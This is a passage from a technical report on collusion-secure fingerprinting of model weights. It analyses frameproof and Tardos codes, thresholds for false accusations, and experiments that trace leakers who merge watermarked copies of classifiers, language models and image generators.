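Random codewords hold up better, though frameproofness has little to do with it. With 1,000 recipients, random 128-bit codewords and a threshold of 95 matching bits, the code is almost certainly 2-frameproof in the exact sense, because the chance that any pair could produce any outsider's codeword is about one in 20 million. But the threshold allows 33 wrong bits, so two colluders who knew an outsider's codeword could pass the threshold for that outsider about 60% of the time. The colluders' codewords agree at about 64 positions, and the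 outsider's differs from them at about half of those, which leaves around 32 bits that the colluders cannot match.

Colluders who don't know an outsider's codeword can do no better than chance at framing that outsider, because the developer drew the codeword independently of theirs. The false-accusation rate per recipient therefore stays at the one in 50 million that the threshold was meant to allow. This protection depends on keeping the codebook secret, since colluders who obtained a copy could choose whom to frame.

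### Does the marking assumption hold for weights?

The original argument for the marking assumption was that colluders would not risk changing content they could not identify as part of a mark, since that might ruin the content. This argument is reasonable for software, where a wrong instruction can crash the program. It is much weaker for a neural network, because a leaker can fine-tune or round every weight and still have a working model. For some cryptographic keys, the assumption can be proved. In *Traceable PRFs*, Maitra and Wu put each bit of a codeword into a separate secret key for a function whose outputs look random. They prove that colluders who all hold the same version of one key cannot change its bit and still have a useful program without breaking the underlying cryptography. No comparable proof exists for the marks in the weights prototypes, so the developer has to test the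 assumption.

Averaging is the easiest case. Karim and colleagues read each bit from the sign of a weighted sum over the network's scaling factors. If two recipients average their factors, the new sum is the average of their two sums. When the two sums have the same sign, their average does too, so a bit that both copies share survives. Where the bits differ, the new bit matches the copy whose sum is larger in absolute value. The assumption therefore holds exactly for the bits that the developer would read from each copy.

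Those aren't always the bits the developer tried to write. When Karim and colleagues tested averages of two copies, the reading was wrong at some of the positions where both codewords agreed: 11.2% of them in the satellite-navigation network and 14.0% in an image classifier. Single copies had similar error rates of 12% and 15%, so averaging probably caused few of these errors. Whatever their cause, the errors have the same effect on a frameproof code. With the single-1 code and 1,000 recipients, an 11.2% error rate would put about 110 stray 1s into the reading, each in the position of a recipient who may have had nothing to do with the leak.

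The developer can write every bit several times and take the majority value. If the errors were independent, 25 repetitions would cut the error rate to less than one in a million per bit, but the 1,000 positions would become 25,000, and Karim and colleagues' network has only 4,800 scaling factors. A code designed to tolerate misread bits would need fewer positions.

Random noise can also break the assumption, since it can flip a bit that all the colluders share. The damage is limited because too much noise makes the model useless. Karim and colleagues added strong noise to a network with a second set of marks, which they read in the same way. The share of wrong bits rose from 4% to 22%, while accuracy fell from 93% to 27%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. This is reassuring for a small classifier, but a large language model might tolerate more noise.

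Colluders can also combine copies without averaging them, for example by taking some layers from one and some from another. Suppose a bit depends on two layers, which contribute +5 and −3 in Alder's copy and −2 and +4 in Birch's. Both sums are +2, so the bit reads 1 in both copies and in any average of them. A model with Birch's first layer and Alder's second has a sum of −5, so the bit reads 0. The colluders have changed a bit that they share, which the marking assumption rules out. They couldn't do this deliberately without knowing the secret coefficients, so the errors should look more like random damage than a planned frame-up.

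*BlackCATT* offers some evidence on this for marks that consist of triggers and replies. It trains the marks on averaged copies so that they survive merging, and tracing still mostly worked when simulated colluders combined randomly picked layers instead of averaging their copies. Marks without that training identified single leakers about as well but failed against coalitions. Fei and colleagues try to prevent collusion by marking image generators so that a merged copy no longer works well, which would leave colluders with no usable merged model to leak.

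Some schemes assume more than the marking assumption. In *DeepMarks*, Chen, Rouhani and colleagues assume that when colluders average their copies, the merged copy reads 1 only where every member has a 1. They choose codewords so that each coalition up to a set size produces a unique string, which would identify all its members without error. This doesn't contradict Boneh and Shaw's theorem, because the colluders can't choose what to write where their copies differ. But the scheme also needs exact readings, and when Karim and colleagues tested a code of this type on their networks, it implicated innocent recipients for half of the coalitions.

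### Colluders who query several copies

When the developer can only send prompts, it has to assume something about replies instead of bits. Nasery and colleagues assume that if every copy in a coalition gives the same reply, the coalition's service gives that reply too. This is plausible, since the copies will agree on most ordinary questions and changing those answers would make the service worse. But if every key belonged to just one copy, the colluders could run their copies side by side and refuse to answer whenever the replies differed, so no key would work.

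The scheme prevents this by allocating keys to copies at random. In the earlier example with 2,048 keys, three colluders share about 29 of them. If they refuse every prompt on which their copies disagree, the 29 shared keys still work, and each colluder scores 29 points. An outsider holds about seven of those keys on average and would need all 29 to tie with them.

The number of keys needed to guarantee this against any strategy grows with 2^c × c^(c+1), where c is the number of colluders, so going from three colluders to four takes about 25 times as many keys. Nasery and colleagues think large coalitions are unlikely because running c copies costs c times as much. That holds for a service that queries all its copies, but colluders who merge their weights into one model pay to run only one. It is also less clear that a merged model will keep every reply that its sources share.

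### Colluders with an unmarked version

A coalition may also have the unmarked model. Nasery and colleagues, for example, put their keys into Llama-3.1-8B, whose unmarked weights Meta has released. The method of Karim and colleagues reads bits from any network of the right shape, including an unmarked one, so colluders who average the unmarked model with their own copies in effect gain an extra member. If the unmarked model reads as 011, the holder of 110 can frame the holder of 010 without an accomplice. The developer can allow for this by reading the unmarked model's bits, treating them as a codeword that every coalition holds, and planning for coalitions one member larger.

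Besides averaging their copies, colluders can also compare a marked copy with the unmarked version to see which weights the marking changed, even where all their codewords agree. Every position is then potentially detectable, so the marking assumption no longer limits what they can write, and no code is frameproof. The code alone no longer protects outsiders, but they are still protected to the extent that the colluders don't know the outsiders' codewords or how a change in the weights translates into a bit.

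A recipient with two differently marked copies can do alone whatever a coalition of two can do. Birch may end up with two such copies if it loses its original and the developer issues a replacement with a new codeword. The developer can avoid this by reusing the old codeword.

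## Using Tardos codes to cap the chance of accusing an innocent

In *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003), Gábor Tardos published a code much shorter than Boneh and Shaw's staircase and proved that, for reasonable error probabilities, no other code can be shorter by more than a constant factor. To protect 100 recipients when all but one might collude, Tardos's code would need roughly 560,000 positions, by an estimate explained below, compared with about 24 million for the staircase. Karim and colleagues use a Tardos code for the marks that trace their copies, and *BlackCATT* uses one for its triggers.

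Unlike the staircase, a Tardos code lets the developer cap the chance of accusing an innocent recipient without knowing how many recipients colluded. The number of colluders affects only the chance of catching them.

### Drawing the codewords

For each position, the developer first draws a secret bias between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any given recipient gets a 1 there. The biases should cluster near 0 and 1, so the developer draws them from the arcsine distribution, whose density at p is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), for example by picking an angle uniformly at random between 0 and 90 degrees and squaring its sine. About 41% of the biases then fall below 0.1 or above 0.9. The developer rules out values extremely close to 0 or 1, because a single such position could dominate a recipient's score. Karim and colleagues set the cutoff at 1/(300c), where c is the largest coalition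 they plan for, so for c = 2 every bias lies between 1/600 and 599/600.

Next the developer draws the codewords. At a position with bias 0.9, each recipient gets a 1 with probability 90%, independently of the other recipients. Two codewords agree at about three quarters of the positions on average, compared with half if every bit were a fair coin flip. To add a recipient later, the developer draws another codeword from the same biases. The developer should keep codewords that look similar, rather than redraw them as it would with ordinary random codewords, because the cap on false accusations requires the codewords to be independent. Near-duplicates are very unlikely at the lengths these codes need.

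### Scoring each recipient

After a leak, the developer reads a word of m bits from the model and gives every recipient points at every position. This is the symmetric score, which Škorić, Katzenbeisser and Celik published in 2008. Tardos's own rule skipped the positions where the leaked word has a 0 and so wasted about half of the evidence. At a position with bias p:

| Leaked bit | Recipient's bit | Points |
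|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +√((1 − p)/p) |
| 1 | 0 | −√(p/(1 − p)) |
| 0 | 1 | −√((1 − p)/p) |
| 0 | 0 | +√(p/(1 − p)) |

Each recipient's score goes up for every bit that matches the leaked copy and down for every bit that differs. Matching a rare bit adds more points than matching a common one, because few innocent recipients would have it. The developer adds up each recipient's points and accuses those whose total exceeds a threshold Z.

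Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar have new codewords of five bits, the biases are 0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, and the developer reads 01110 from a leaked model.

| Recipient | Codeword | Points at each position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 01100 | +1, +2, +0.5, −3, +0.33 | 0.83 |
| Birch | 01110 | +1, +2, +0.5, +0.33, +0.33 | 4.17 |
| Cedar | 00110 | +1, −0.5, +0.5, +0.33, +0.33 | 1.67 |

Alder and Cedar both agree with the leaked word at four positions out of five, but Alder's score is half of Cedar's. Alder has a 0 at the fourth position, where nine recipients in ten have a 1, and a model made from Alder's copy should have shown that 0. Birch has the highest score, but five positions are far too few for an accusation, because an innocent recipient would have the codeword 01110 with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 6.5%.

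A match earns 1/√(p(1 − p)) more points than a mismatch, whichever bit the leaked word has. The score therefore ranks recipients by how many positions they match in the leaked word, with more weight on positions where the bias is extreme. *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019) uses this fact to replace the four cases with a simpler equivalent score. The four-case version is more convenient here because an innocent recipient's average score is zero.

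### Why an innocent's score stays near zero

Take one position with bias p, and suppose the leaked bit is 1. An innocent recipient has a 1 there with probability p and gains √((1 − p)/p), or has a 0 with probability 1 − p and loses √(p/(1 − p)). The average is

p × √((1 − p)/p) − (1 − p) × √(p/(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p)) − √(p(1 − p)) = 0.

The average of the squared points is p × (1 − p)/p + (1 − p) × p/(1 − p) = 1. If the leaked bit is 0, the plus and minus signs swap, but the average and the average square stay the same. The innocent's bits are independent across positions, so the score for the whole codeword has mean 0 and variance m. With 512 positions, the standard deviation is about 22.6.

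This argument holds for any string read from the leaked model, because the randomness comes from the developer's own draw of the innocent recipient's codeword. The false-accusation proof in *Optimization of Memory Usage in Tardos's Fingerprinting Codes* also takes the probability over that draw. The argument does not depend on the coalition's size or how the coalition combines its copies. It does not need the marking assumption, which experiments on weights leave in some doubt. Unlike the threshold of Fernandez and colleagues, it also does not require the bits read from an unmarked model to behave like coin flips.

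### What the leaked word must not reveal

The proof assumes only that, once the biases are known, the leaked word reveals nothing further about an innocent recipient's codeword. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) explains intuitively that the score measures the correlation between the leaked word and a codeword, and that colluders cannot make their output correlate with a codeword they don't know.

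If Alder and Birch learned Cedar's codeword, they could write Cedar's bit wherever their own codewords differ. The result is Boneh and Shaw's majority vote of the three codewords, and it scores the same as if all three had produced it together. With 512 positions, each of the three would average about 109 points. With ten recipients and the threshold worked out below, Cedar would be accused more often than not.

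The developer can also break the premise. Karim and colleagues point out that the way the suspect model was selected must not depend on the innocent's codeword either. Suppose a developer reads a damaged model with twenty different settings and keeps the reading that best fits Cedar. The developer has then used Cedar's codeword to choose the extracted word, so Cedar's score no longer averages zero. Telling outsiders which recipients scored highly is also risky if the same colluders may leak again, because they can adjust the next model in response.

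The proof does not protect a recipient whose copy was stolen, because the leaked model does contain its codeword.

Leaking the biases puts innocents at less risk than leaking the codewords. The proof already assumes the biases are known, so publishing them would not raise an innocent's average score, but it would help colluders escape. At every position where their copies differ, two colluders who know the bias can write whichever bit lowers their combined score. With 512 positions, this cuts their average from 163 points each to about 81. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (2010), which adapts the code to hide a buyer's full codeword from the developer, describes the biases as the code's secret key. Leaking the whole codebook is worse because it also exposes the innocents' codewords.

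### Setting the threshold

In this section, e is the roster-wide false-accusation rate. The developer divides e by the number of recipients, N, as *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (2011) does, and allows each recipient a false-accusation rate of e/N.

If an innocent's score followed a bell curve with variance m, it would exceed Z with probability at most exp(−Z²/(2m)). Setting this equal to e/N gives the simple threshold

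Z = √(2m × ln(N/e)).

A source's average score is also easy to work out. A lone leaker whose mark survives undamaged agrees with the leaked word everywhere. It earns 2√(p(1 − p)) on average at a position with bias p. Averaged over the arcsine distribution, this is 2/π, or about 0.64 points per position, and 512 positions give about 326 points. (Cutting off the extreme biases raises this by about 5%, which the figures below ignore.)

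Colluders share those 326 points. Suppose Alder has a 1 and Birch a 0 at some position. If they write a 1, Alder gains √((1 − p)/p) and Birch loses √(p/(1 − p)). Their combined score rises if p is below one half and falls if it is above, and they don't know which. For two colluders, these rises and falls cancel on average under any symmetric distribution of biases. Under the arcsine distribution, they cancel for coalitions of every size. The expected total therefore comes only from positions where all members agree, which they cannot change under the marking assumption. Summed over the members and averaged over the whole code, this total is 2/π points per position. The colluders can shift points among themselves but cannot reduce the total on average, so two colluders average 163 points each and three average 109.

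At m = 512 and a roster-wide rate of 0.001, the threshold compares with these averages as follows:

| Recipients | Threshold | Lone leaker (326) | Each of two colluders (163) | Each of three colluders (109) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97 | far above | above | just above |
| 1,000 | 119 | far above | above | below |
| 100,000 | 137 | far above | above by 26 | below |

As the number of recipients grows, the developer can keep the chance of accusing any innocent recipient at 0.001 by raising the threshold, but will begin to miss coalitions of three. The protection fails only if the developer doesn't raise the threshold. With 100,000 recipients and a threshold of 97, the chance of accusing at least one innocent recipient would be about 60%, even if scores followed a bell curve exactly.

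With 1,000 recipients and 50 suspect models, N becomes 50,000 and the threshold rises from 119 to 135. The developer can then accuse everyone above the threshold or only the highest scorer above it. Accusing only the highest scorer is safer for innocent recipients, because an innocent would have to pass the threshold and outscore every colluder to be accused.

### How long the code has to be

The developer can estimate the length by finding the m at which an average colluder just reaches the threshold. In a coalition of c, the average score is 2m/(πc). Setting this equal to √(2m × ln(N/e)) and solving for m gives

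m = (π²/2) × c² × ln(N/e).

For coalitions of 10 and a roster-wide false-accusation rate of 0.001, the code length is about 6,800 bits for 1,000 recipients and 10,200 bits for a million. The code grows by only half when the roster grows a thousandfold, but it quadruples when the coalition size doubles. *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010) proves that for very large coalitions, the arcsine distribution is the developer's best choice and the colluders' best attack is to copy the bit of a randomly chosen member at each position.

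*Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* notes that, for small coalitions, drawing the biases from certain short lists of fixed values gives shorter codes than drawing them from the arcsine distribution.

At exactly the estimated length, the average colluder only just reaches the threshold, so a developer who wants to catch coalitions reliably needs more bits. The lengths that researchers have proved sufficient are also much longer than the estimate. Tardos's proof uses a constant of 100, where the estimate uses π²/2, or about 4.93. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, cut his length to about a quarter by optimising constants he had chosen arbitrarily, and let the developer set the rate of false accusations separately from the rate of missed colluders. *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* reports that 46 is enough for coalitions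 of more than nine, if the developer tolerates many more missed colluders than false accusations. For the symmetric score, Karim and colleagues quote a proven constant of 23.79 from *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011).

| Constant | Basis | Bits for c = 10, 1,000 recipients, e = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Tardos's original proof | 138,000 |
| 46 | Improved analysis of Tardos's code | 64,000 |
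| 23.79 | Proof for the symmetric score | 33,000 |
| 4.93 | Estimate | 6,800 |

The code length actually needed is probably much closer to the bottom of the table than the top. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* notes that its proof uses several loose bounds, so shorter codes may well be safe even where the proof fails.

A damaged mark also needs a longer code. If a fraction q of the bits flip at random after the colluders merge their copies, the estimated length grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q)², which is about two when q is 15%. The flips shrink the colluders' scores towards zero but leave an innocent's average at zero, so the result is again missed colluders. The number of places to store the code may be a harder limit. Even the estimated 6,800 bits outnumber the 4,800 scaling factors in which Karim and colleagues hide their marks, although a large language model has far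 more weights available.

### Checking the bound for each recovered word

The simple threshold is only approximate because an innocent recipient's score does not exactly follow a bell curve. In the code that Karim and colleagues designed for two colluders, a single position with a bias of 1/600 can add 24.5 points, more than the standard deviation of the entire 512-bit score.

How well the bell curve predicts innocent recipients' scores depends on the leaked word. At a position with bias 0.1, a leaked 1 gives an innocent recipient a 10% chance of gaining 3 points and a 90% chance of losing a third of a point. A leaked 0 reverses the gains and losses. Both cases have mean 0 and variance 1, but only a leaked 1 can raise the score by 3 points at that position. If the leaked word has rare bits at many positions, more innocent recipients will reach a high score than the bell curve predicts.

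Karim and colleagues give a formula for a threshold that is safe for every possible word and every possible set of biases. With 512 bits and 10 recipients, this threshold is about 198, which is above the 163 points that each of two colluders can expect. With 100,000 recipients, it is about 354, and the developer would miss most lone leakers. Karim and colleagues get a lower threshold by taking into account that the biases are random. For 10 recipients, a threshold of 111 keeps the roster-wide rate at or below 0.001, averaged over the draw of biases, whatever word the colluders leak. They also prove that with this threshold, if 4% of the bits flip at random, the developer misses both members of a pair less than 1% of the time.

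Once a model has leaked, however, the developer has to deal with only one word, and it knows the biases. The remaining uncertainty is how many points an innocent's random codeword would earn against that word. With five positions the developer could list all 32 possible codewords and add up the probabilities of those that score above the threshold. With 512 positions it can't, so Karim and colleagues calculate an upper bound instead:

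1. **Choose a positive number α.** Any value gives a valid bound, and the program searches for one that makes the bound small.

2. **Calculate one factor for each position.** This is the average of exp(α × points) over the innocent's two possible bits. At a position with bias 0.1 and a leaked 1, it is 0.1 × exp(3α) + 0.9 × exp(−α/3).

3. **Multiply the factors together.** The product is the average of exp(α × score) for an innocent, because the innocent's bits are independent.

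4. **Multiply by N × exp(−αZ).** The result is an upper bound on the probability that any innocent scores above Z.

The program carries a lower and an upper limit through every step of this calculation (interval arithmetic), so rounding can't make the bound look smaller than it is. If the bound is within the error budget, Karim and colleagues call the result a certificate. Anyone who has the leaked word, the biases and the number of recipients can repeat the calculation.

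In their procedure, the developer first compares the scores with a threshold close to the simple one. For 10 recipients it is about 101 instead of 97, because half of the budget goes to detecting inverted marks. A score above the threshold gives a certified accusation if the certificate passes. If the certificate fails, the score gives an uncertified lead, which can justify further investigation but has no calibrated error rate. In their tests, all 880 certificates for accusations passed.

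A certificate covers only the arithmetic and cannot show that the colluders knew nothing of the innocent recipients' codewords. Karim and colleagues say that their certificates do not establish this premise for a real deployment.

### Scores that catch more colluders

The symmetric score doesn't depend on how the colluders combined their copies. A score that does can catch more of them, and *Enhanced blind decoding of Tardos codes with new map-based functions* (2013) describes a very large gap between the symmetric score and one computed with knowledge of the attack. But the developer has to guess the attack, and the paper reports that, for scores based on such a guess, nobody has found the worst-case attack or a bound on false accusations that covers every coalition size. The check for each recovered word should in principle work for these scores too, if the developer fixes the points before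 comparing the word with any recipient's codeword, but the developer would still need the check to pass.

Tardos codes also work when the developer can only query the leaked model. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023), in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, train each copy of an image classifier to give its own labels to a set of secret trigger images, so each codeword position holds one of ten labels instead of one of two bits. Each label has its own bias at each position. A recipient gains √((1 − p)/p) if its label matches the leaked one and loses √(p/(1 − p)) otherwise, where p is the bias of the leaked label. As in the leaked-1 case above, an innocent's score has mean 0 and a variance equal to the number of triggers. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González warn that a merged classifier may answer a trigger with a label that none of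 the colluders' copies would give. This would break the marking assumption and help colluders escape, but it would not by itself raise an innocent's average score.

To expose fewer triggers, they recompute the evidence after each query and stop as soon as it is strong enough. They accuse a recipient when its points would be about a million times as likely if it had colluded as if it had not. They estimate both probabilities by simulating random coalitions of six, the largest size they plan for. The false-accusation rate therefore depends on how closely the real leak resembles the simulated ones, whereas the fixed threshold relies only on the draw of the codewords. They suggest the fixed threshold as an additional stopping rule.

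## What experiments on marked models show about false accusations

How well codes protect innocent recipients depends on assumptions, such as that the marks are read without error or that colluders know nothing about an innocent recipient's codeword. Several research groups have merged marked copies of real networks or combined the copies' replies, and a few have counted how often the tracer accused someone outside the coalition.

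### A code that needs perfect readings

In *DeepMarks* (2019), Chen and colleagues took their codewords from a balanced incomplete block design, in which every pair of recipients has the same small number of 0s in common. They reported no false alarms on small image classifiers. For example, a very small design gives seven recipients seven-bit codewords, each with three 0s, and any two codewords share exactly one 0.

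Suppose the first two recipients average their copies, and the averaged copy has a 1 only where both of theirs do. The developer reads 0000011 and names every recipient whose 0s are all in positions where that reading also has a 0. Then suppose the developer misreads the 1 at position 6 as a 0.

| Recipient | Codeword | Named from 0000011 | Named from 0000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (colluder) | 0001111 | yes | yes |
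| Second (colluder) | 0110011 | yes | yes |
| Third | 0111100 | no | no |
| Fourth | 1010101 | no | yes |
| Fifth | 1011010 | no | no |
| Sixth | 1100110 | no | no |
| Seventh | 1101001 | no | yes |

Misreading a single 1 as a 0 implicates two innocent recipients, and the developer cannot tell them from the colluders by the reading alone. Misreading a 0 as a 1 only removes names from the list of suspects. As long as no more than two recipients collude, an innocent recipient is therefore at risk only when the developer misreads a 1 that all the colluders share.

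Karim and colleagues blame misread shared bits for the failures of the *DeepMarks*-style comparator they tested alongside their own scheme, ZK-Trace. The comparator accused an innocent station in half of all the coalitions, and in 58% of those small enough for the code to handle. If it misread shared bits 11.2% of the time, the rate for their own marks in averaged pairs on the satellite data, it would misread at least one in 21% of coalitions with two shared 1s and 51% of those with six.

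It seems odd that the comparator did worse within its design limit than beyond it, but this may be because the largest coalitions included eight of the ten stations and left only two innocent ones to accuse.

The researchers who built this comparator were promoting a rival scheme, and the result depends on their design choices. A version that wrote each bit several times and took the majority reading would have misread fewer shared 1s and might have accused far fewer innocent recipients. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of code fails badly when the readings contain errors, but weaker evidence about how often the original *DeepMarks* would accuse an innocent recipient.

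### Tardos codes on a small classifier

To test ZK-Trace, Karim and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, on recordings of interference with satellite navigation and, separately, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Most tests had ten simulated stations as recipients, and some had 40.

In the strictest test, the tracer could accuse a station only if the certificate for that reading passed, with a total error budget of 0.001 per investigation. The test used 16 sets of ten marked copies and covered every copy alone and the average of every pair within each set. The tracer never named an innocent station. It named the right station for all 160 single copies and at least one colluder for 712 of the 720 averaged pairs. The eight failures were all CIFAR-10 pairs.

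Making no false accusations in 880 tests is a good result, but it cannot confirm an error rate of one in 1,000. A procedure with exactly that error rate would pass 880 independent tests without a false accusation about 41% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result rules out only rates above about 0.34%. The tests were also not independent, because they all used the same 160 copies. The assurance of a one-in-1,000 rate therefore comes from the certificate's arithmetic and its premise, and the experiment showed no visible sign that it failed in these networks.

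The researchers also tested larger coalitions, accusing anyone who scored above the threshold without requiring a certificate. They averaged results over 20 random coalitions of each size on each dataset. The tracer caught every pair. It caught 95% of the coalitions of three on the satellite data and 75% on CIFAR-10, but for coalitions of eight it caught 15% on the satellite data and none on CIFAR-10. No innocent recipient scored above the threshold in any of these tests, or in the tests with 40 stations, where the tracer identified all 800 single copies.

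A second kind of mark, placed in the network's internal response to 2,048 fixed inputs, did better against large coalitions because it has room for a longer code. With these marks, the tracer caught every sampled coalition of five and again accused no innocent recipient. In line with the theory, coalitions larger than the code was designed for could escape more easily, but innocent recipients were no more likely to be accused.

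Some tests involved deliberate framing. Besides its secret codeword, each station has a public mark in the shared model that anyone can copy. In ten trials, the researchers copied a victim's public mark perfectly, but the tracer, which relies on the secret codewords, never accused the victim. In 400 further trials, they altered the bits read from merged copies to follow the coalition's majority, and the tracer accused no innocent station. They note, however, that this simulation did not steer a model towards a chosen innocent station.

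When the researchers simulated stations whose receivers differed in signal strength and noise, tracing still succeeded in all 100 trials, but isolation, which means naming the owner of a single copy without accusing anyone innocent, fell towards chance. If successful tracing here means that the tracer named the owner, then isolation would have failed because the tracer also named someone else. The paper doesn't report how many innocents were accused in this test, so this is only a possibility.

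### Keys that several recipients share

Nasery and colleagues tested their random allocation of secret keys with 2,048 copies of a model. Each copy had a 0.243 probability of receiving any given key. Three colluders ran their copies side by side and tried giving the majority's reply, giving the minority's reply, and refusing to answer whenever the copies disagreed. The developer named a colluder almost every time, whichever tactic they used, once there were more than 2,048 keys in total, or about 500 per copy.

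The paper reports this detection rate but doesn't count false accusations separately. The false-accusation rate can be calculated from it, because the developer always names the highest scorer and so names an innocent recipient whenever it fails to name a colluder. Where the detection rate is 90%, the false-accusation rate is 10%.

The refusal tactic shows why small sets of keys are dangerous. Only the keys that all three colluders hold still work, about 1.4% of the total (0.243³), and an innocent who happens to have all of them ties with the colluders. With seven surviving keys, the chance of this is 0.243⁷ for any one innocent, or about one in 20,000. There are 2,045 innocents, however, so the chance that at least one of them ties is about 10%. Averaging over the number of keys that might survive gives these figures:

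| Total keys | Average surviving keys | Chance that some innocent ties | Chance that at least 12 keys survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 7.3 | 30% | 7% |
| 1,024 | 14.7 | 0.7% | 80% |
| 2,048 | 29.4 | below 1 in 2 million | above 99.9% |

With 512 keys, a developer who broke ties at random would name an innocent recipient about 17% of the time. A smaller roster helps, but not enough, because the chance of a tie at 512 keys is still about 9% with 100 recipients instead of 2,048.

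The last column suggests that the developer could reduce false accusations by waiting until it has seen at least 12 marked replies before accusing anyone. The chance that any innocent recipient ties under the refusal tactic would then be below one in 10,000. With too few keys, the developer would miss leakers instead of accusing innocent recipients. The developer would rarely be able to accuse anyone with 512 keys, but nearly always could with 2,048.

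Colluders can make a false accusation more likely by also giving the marked reply to some keys that only one of them has. Nasery and colleagues include this tactic in the "optimal" attack they test. Suppose three colluders share seven keys, and each also gives the marked reply to two keys that the other two lack. The developer sees 13 marked replies, and each colluder scores nine. An innocent recipient has each of those 13 keys with probability 0.243. Among 2,045 innocent recipients, at least one scores nine or more about 80% of the time, and at least one outscores all three colluders about 18% of the time. The extra replies add two points to each colluder's score but give innocent recipients six more chances to score.

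The attack assumes, in the colluders' favour, that they can recognise keys on sight. With 29 shared keys, about the average for 2,048, and each colluder giving away ten, the chance that any innocent recipient reaches the colluders' score is below one in a million.

These calculations assume that every copy still responds to its keys. That may not hold if the three colluders each fine-tuned their copies separately. If each copy kept 77% of its keys, as in the test with 1,024 keys, and the copies lost keys independently, only about 46% of the keys they shared would survive in all three. The average number of surviving keys would fall from 29 to 13, and the chance of a tie would rise from almost nothing to about 1.5%. Nasery and colleagues leave the combination of fine-tuning and collusion to future work.

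### Triggers trained on everyone's codewords

*BlackCATT* is the only one of these studies that loosened its threshold to see whom the tracer would accuse. It marks copies of two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-18, that 20, 40 or 60 data-owners train together. Each copy gives its own Tardos-coded labels to a shared set of secret trigger images (250 by default), as in the earlier classifier scheme of Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González. Most of the paper's results concern missed leakers, such as how often the tracer failed to accuse anyone after the colluders pruned and fine-tuned a merged model.

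The paper reports no false accusations at its normal error-rate setting of one in a million. Because a rate that low is impossible to measure directly, the researchers raised it to 10% and tested random coalitions.

| Data-owners | One leaker | Two colluders | Five colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
| 60 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |

Merged copies therefore matched outsiders, but only under a threshold that no careful developer would use. The pattern is plausible because the tracer stops as soon as anyone's score crosses the threshold. A lone leaker's score crosses it quickly, while five colluders split the points, which leaves more time for an outsider's score to cross first.

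The researchers also queried 250 unmarked models that they had trained separately, and the tracer accused one of the 60 owners for 8.4% of them. They compare this with the 10% they had allowed, but their threshold formula limits only the chance of falsely accusing one owner at one point in the questioning. It does not account for the number of owners or for checking the scores after each of 250 triggers, so it did not guarantee a total rate below 10%. At the normal setting, adding up the formula's limit over all owners and checks gives a total of at most 1.5% (60 × 250 × 0.000001), if its assumptions hold.

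Those assumptions are in doubt. A Tardos code requires the leaked model's answers to be independent of innocent people's codewords, but *BlackCATT* repeatedly adjusts the trigger images so that all the copies learn their assigned labels more easily. The paper acknowledges that the images could take on features tied to particular labels. The training that makes the marks survive merging could also undermine this independence. It averages each copy with those of five other owners and trains the result towards the labels of one owner or the other, so a copy may hold traces of innocent people's codewords.

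The researchers tried, and rejected, drawing the biases so that all labels were about equally common, which an earlier study had found better for catching colluders. In some cases this setting produced "non-negligible false accusations against specific users", mostly with VGG16, after colluders had heavily pruned a merged model and retrained it. The retraining removed most of the mark, and the network went back to its ordinary way of labelling the triggers. An owner whose assigned labels happened to resemble the network's ordinary labels would have scored points on many triggers.

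A false match caused by the way a leaked copy was modified is worse than a chance match, because a second leak modified in the same way would probably point to the same innocent recipient again. Before issuing any copies, a developer can check for this problem by merging, pruning and retraining test copies and seeing whether the same innocent recipients keep scoring high.

### Merged image generators that stop working

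For text-to-image models, Fei and colleagues instead try to ruin any model that colluders make by merging their copies. They doubt that the marks in text-to-image models can hold enough bits for a collusion-secure code, and they object that a code only helps to identify colluders after they have colluded.

Before issuing a copy, the developer rearranges and rescales some of its parameters and flips their signs. These changes differ for each user but don't affect the model's pictures. One copy might store a parameter as 2 while another stores it as −2 and reverses the sign at a later step, so the average of the two is 0.

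In a test with Stable Diffusion v2, a widely used open image generator, a defence against collusion made merged copies produce worse pictures. Merging two copies raised the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, from 23 to 79 (lower is better). With existing methods that lack this defence, the merged model could still produce good pictures, and the marks in them matched none of the colluders well.

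To measure how often a merged copy points to an outsider, a researcher would have to compare the marks in the merged model's pictures with every codeword in the codebook and count the outsiders whose codewords pass the threshold. Neither the loss of picture quality nor the poor match with the colluders shows this rate.

The defence should deter colluders who want a model they can use or sell. It gives less protection against colluders who want to incriminate someone, since they may not care about picture quality, although a developer is also less likely to investigate a leak of a model that barely works. If colluders learned to undo the changes before averaging, the merged model would work again, and only the match threshold would protect outsiders.

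### Small models and short rosters

None of these experiments used a frontier-scale language model. The classifiers have millions of weights, and Llama-3.1-8B, the language model in Nasery and colleagues' collusion test, has 8 billion, compared with 117 billion for gpt-oss-120b. A larger model has room for longer codes, which should make both kinds of error rarer. But the marks must also leave the model accurate enough for customers to accept. Karim and colleagues' marked copies lost about 4.5 percentage points of accuracy or more, which few buyers of an expensive model would tolerate. A fainter mark would reduce that loss but may be harder to read after merging.

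The experiments that averaged weights and counted accusations against recipients outside the coalition were also small, the largest being the one in *BlackCATT*, with 60 data-owners. Nasery and colleagues had 2,048 recipients, but their colluders combined the models' replies, not their weights. Real licensees might also alter their copies more than the simulated colluders did. A licensee would probably fine-tune its copy on its own data before colluding, whereas the coalitions in ZK-Trace averaged copies as the developer had issued them.

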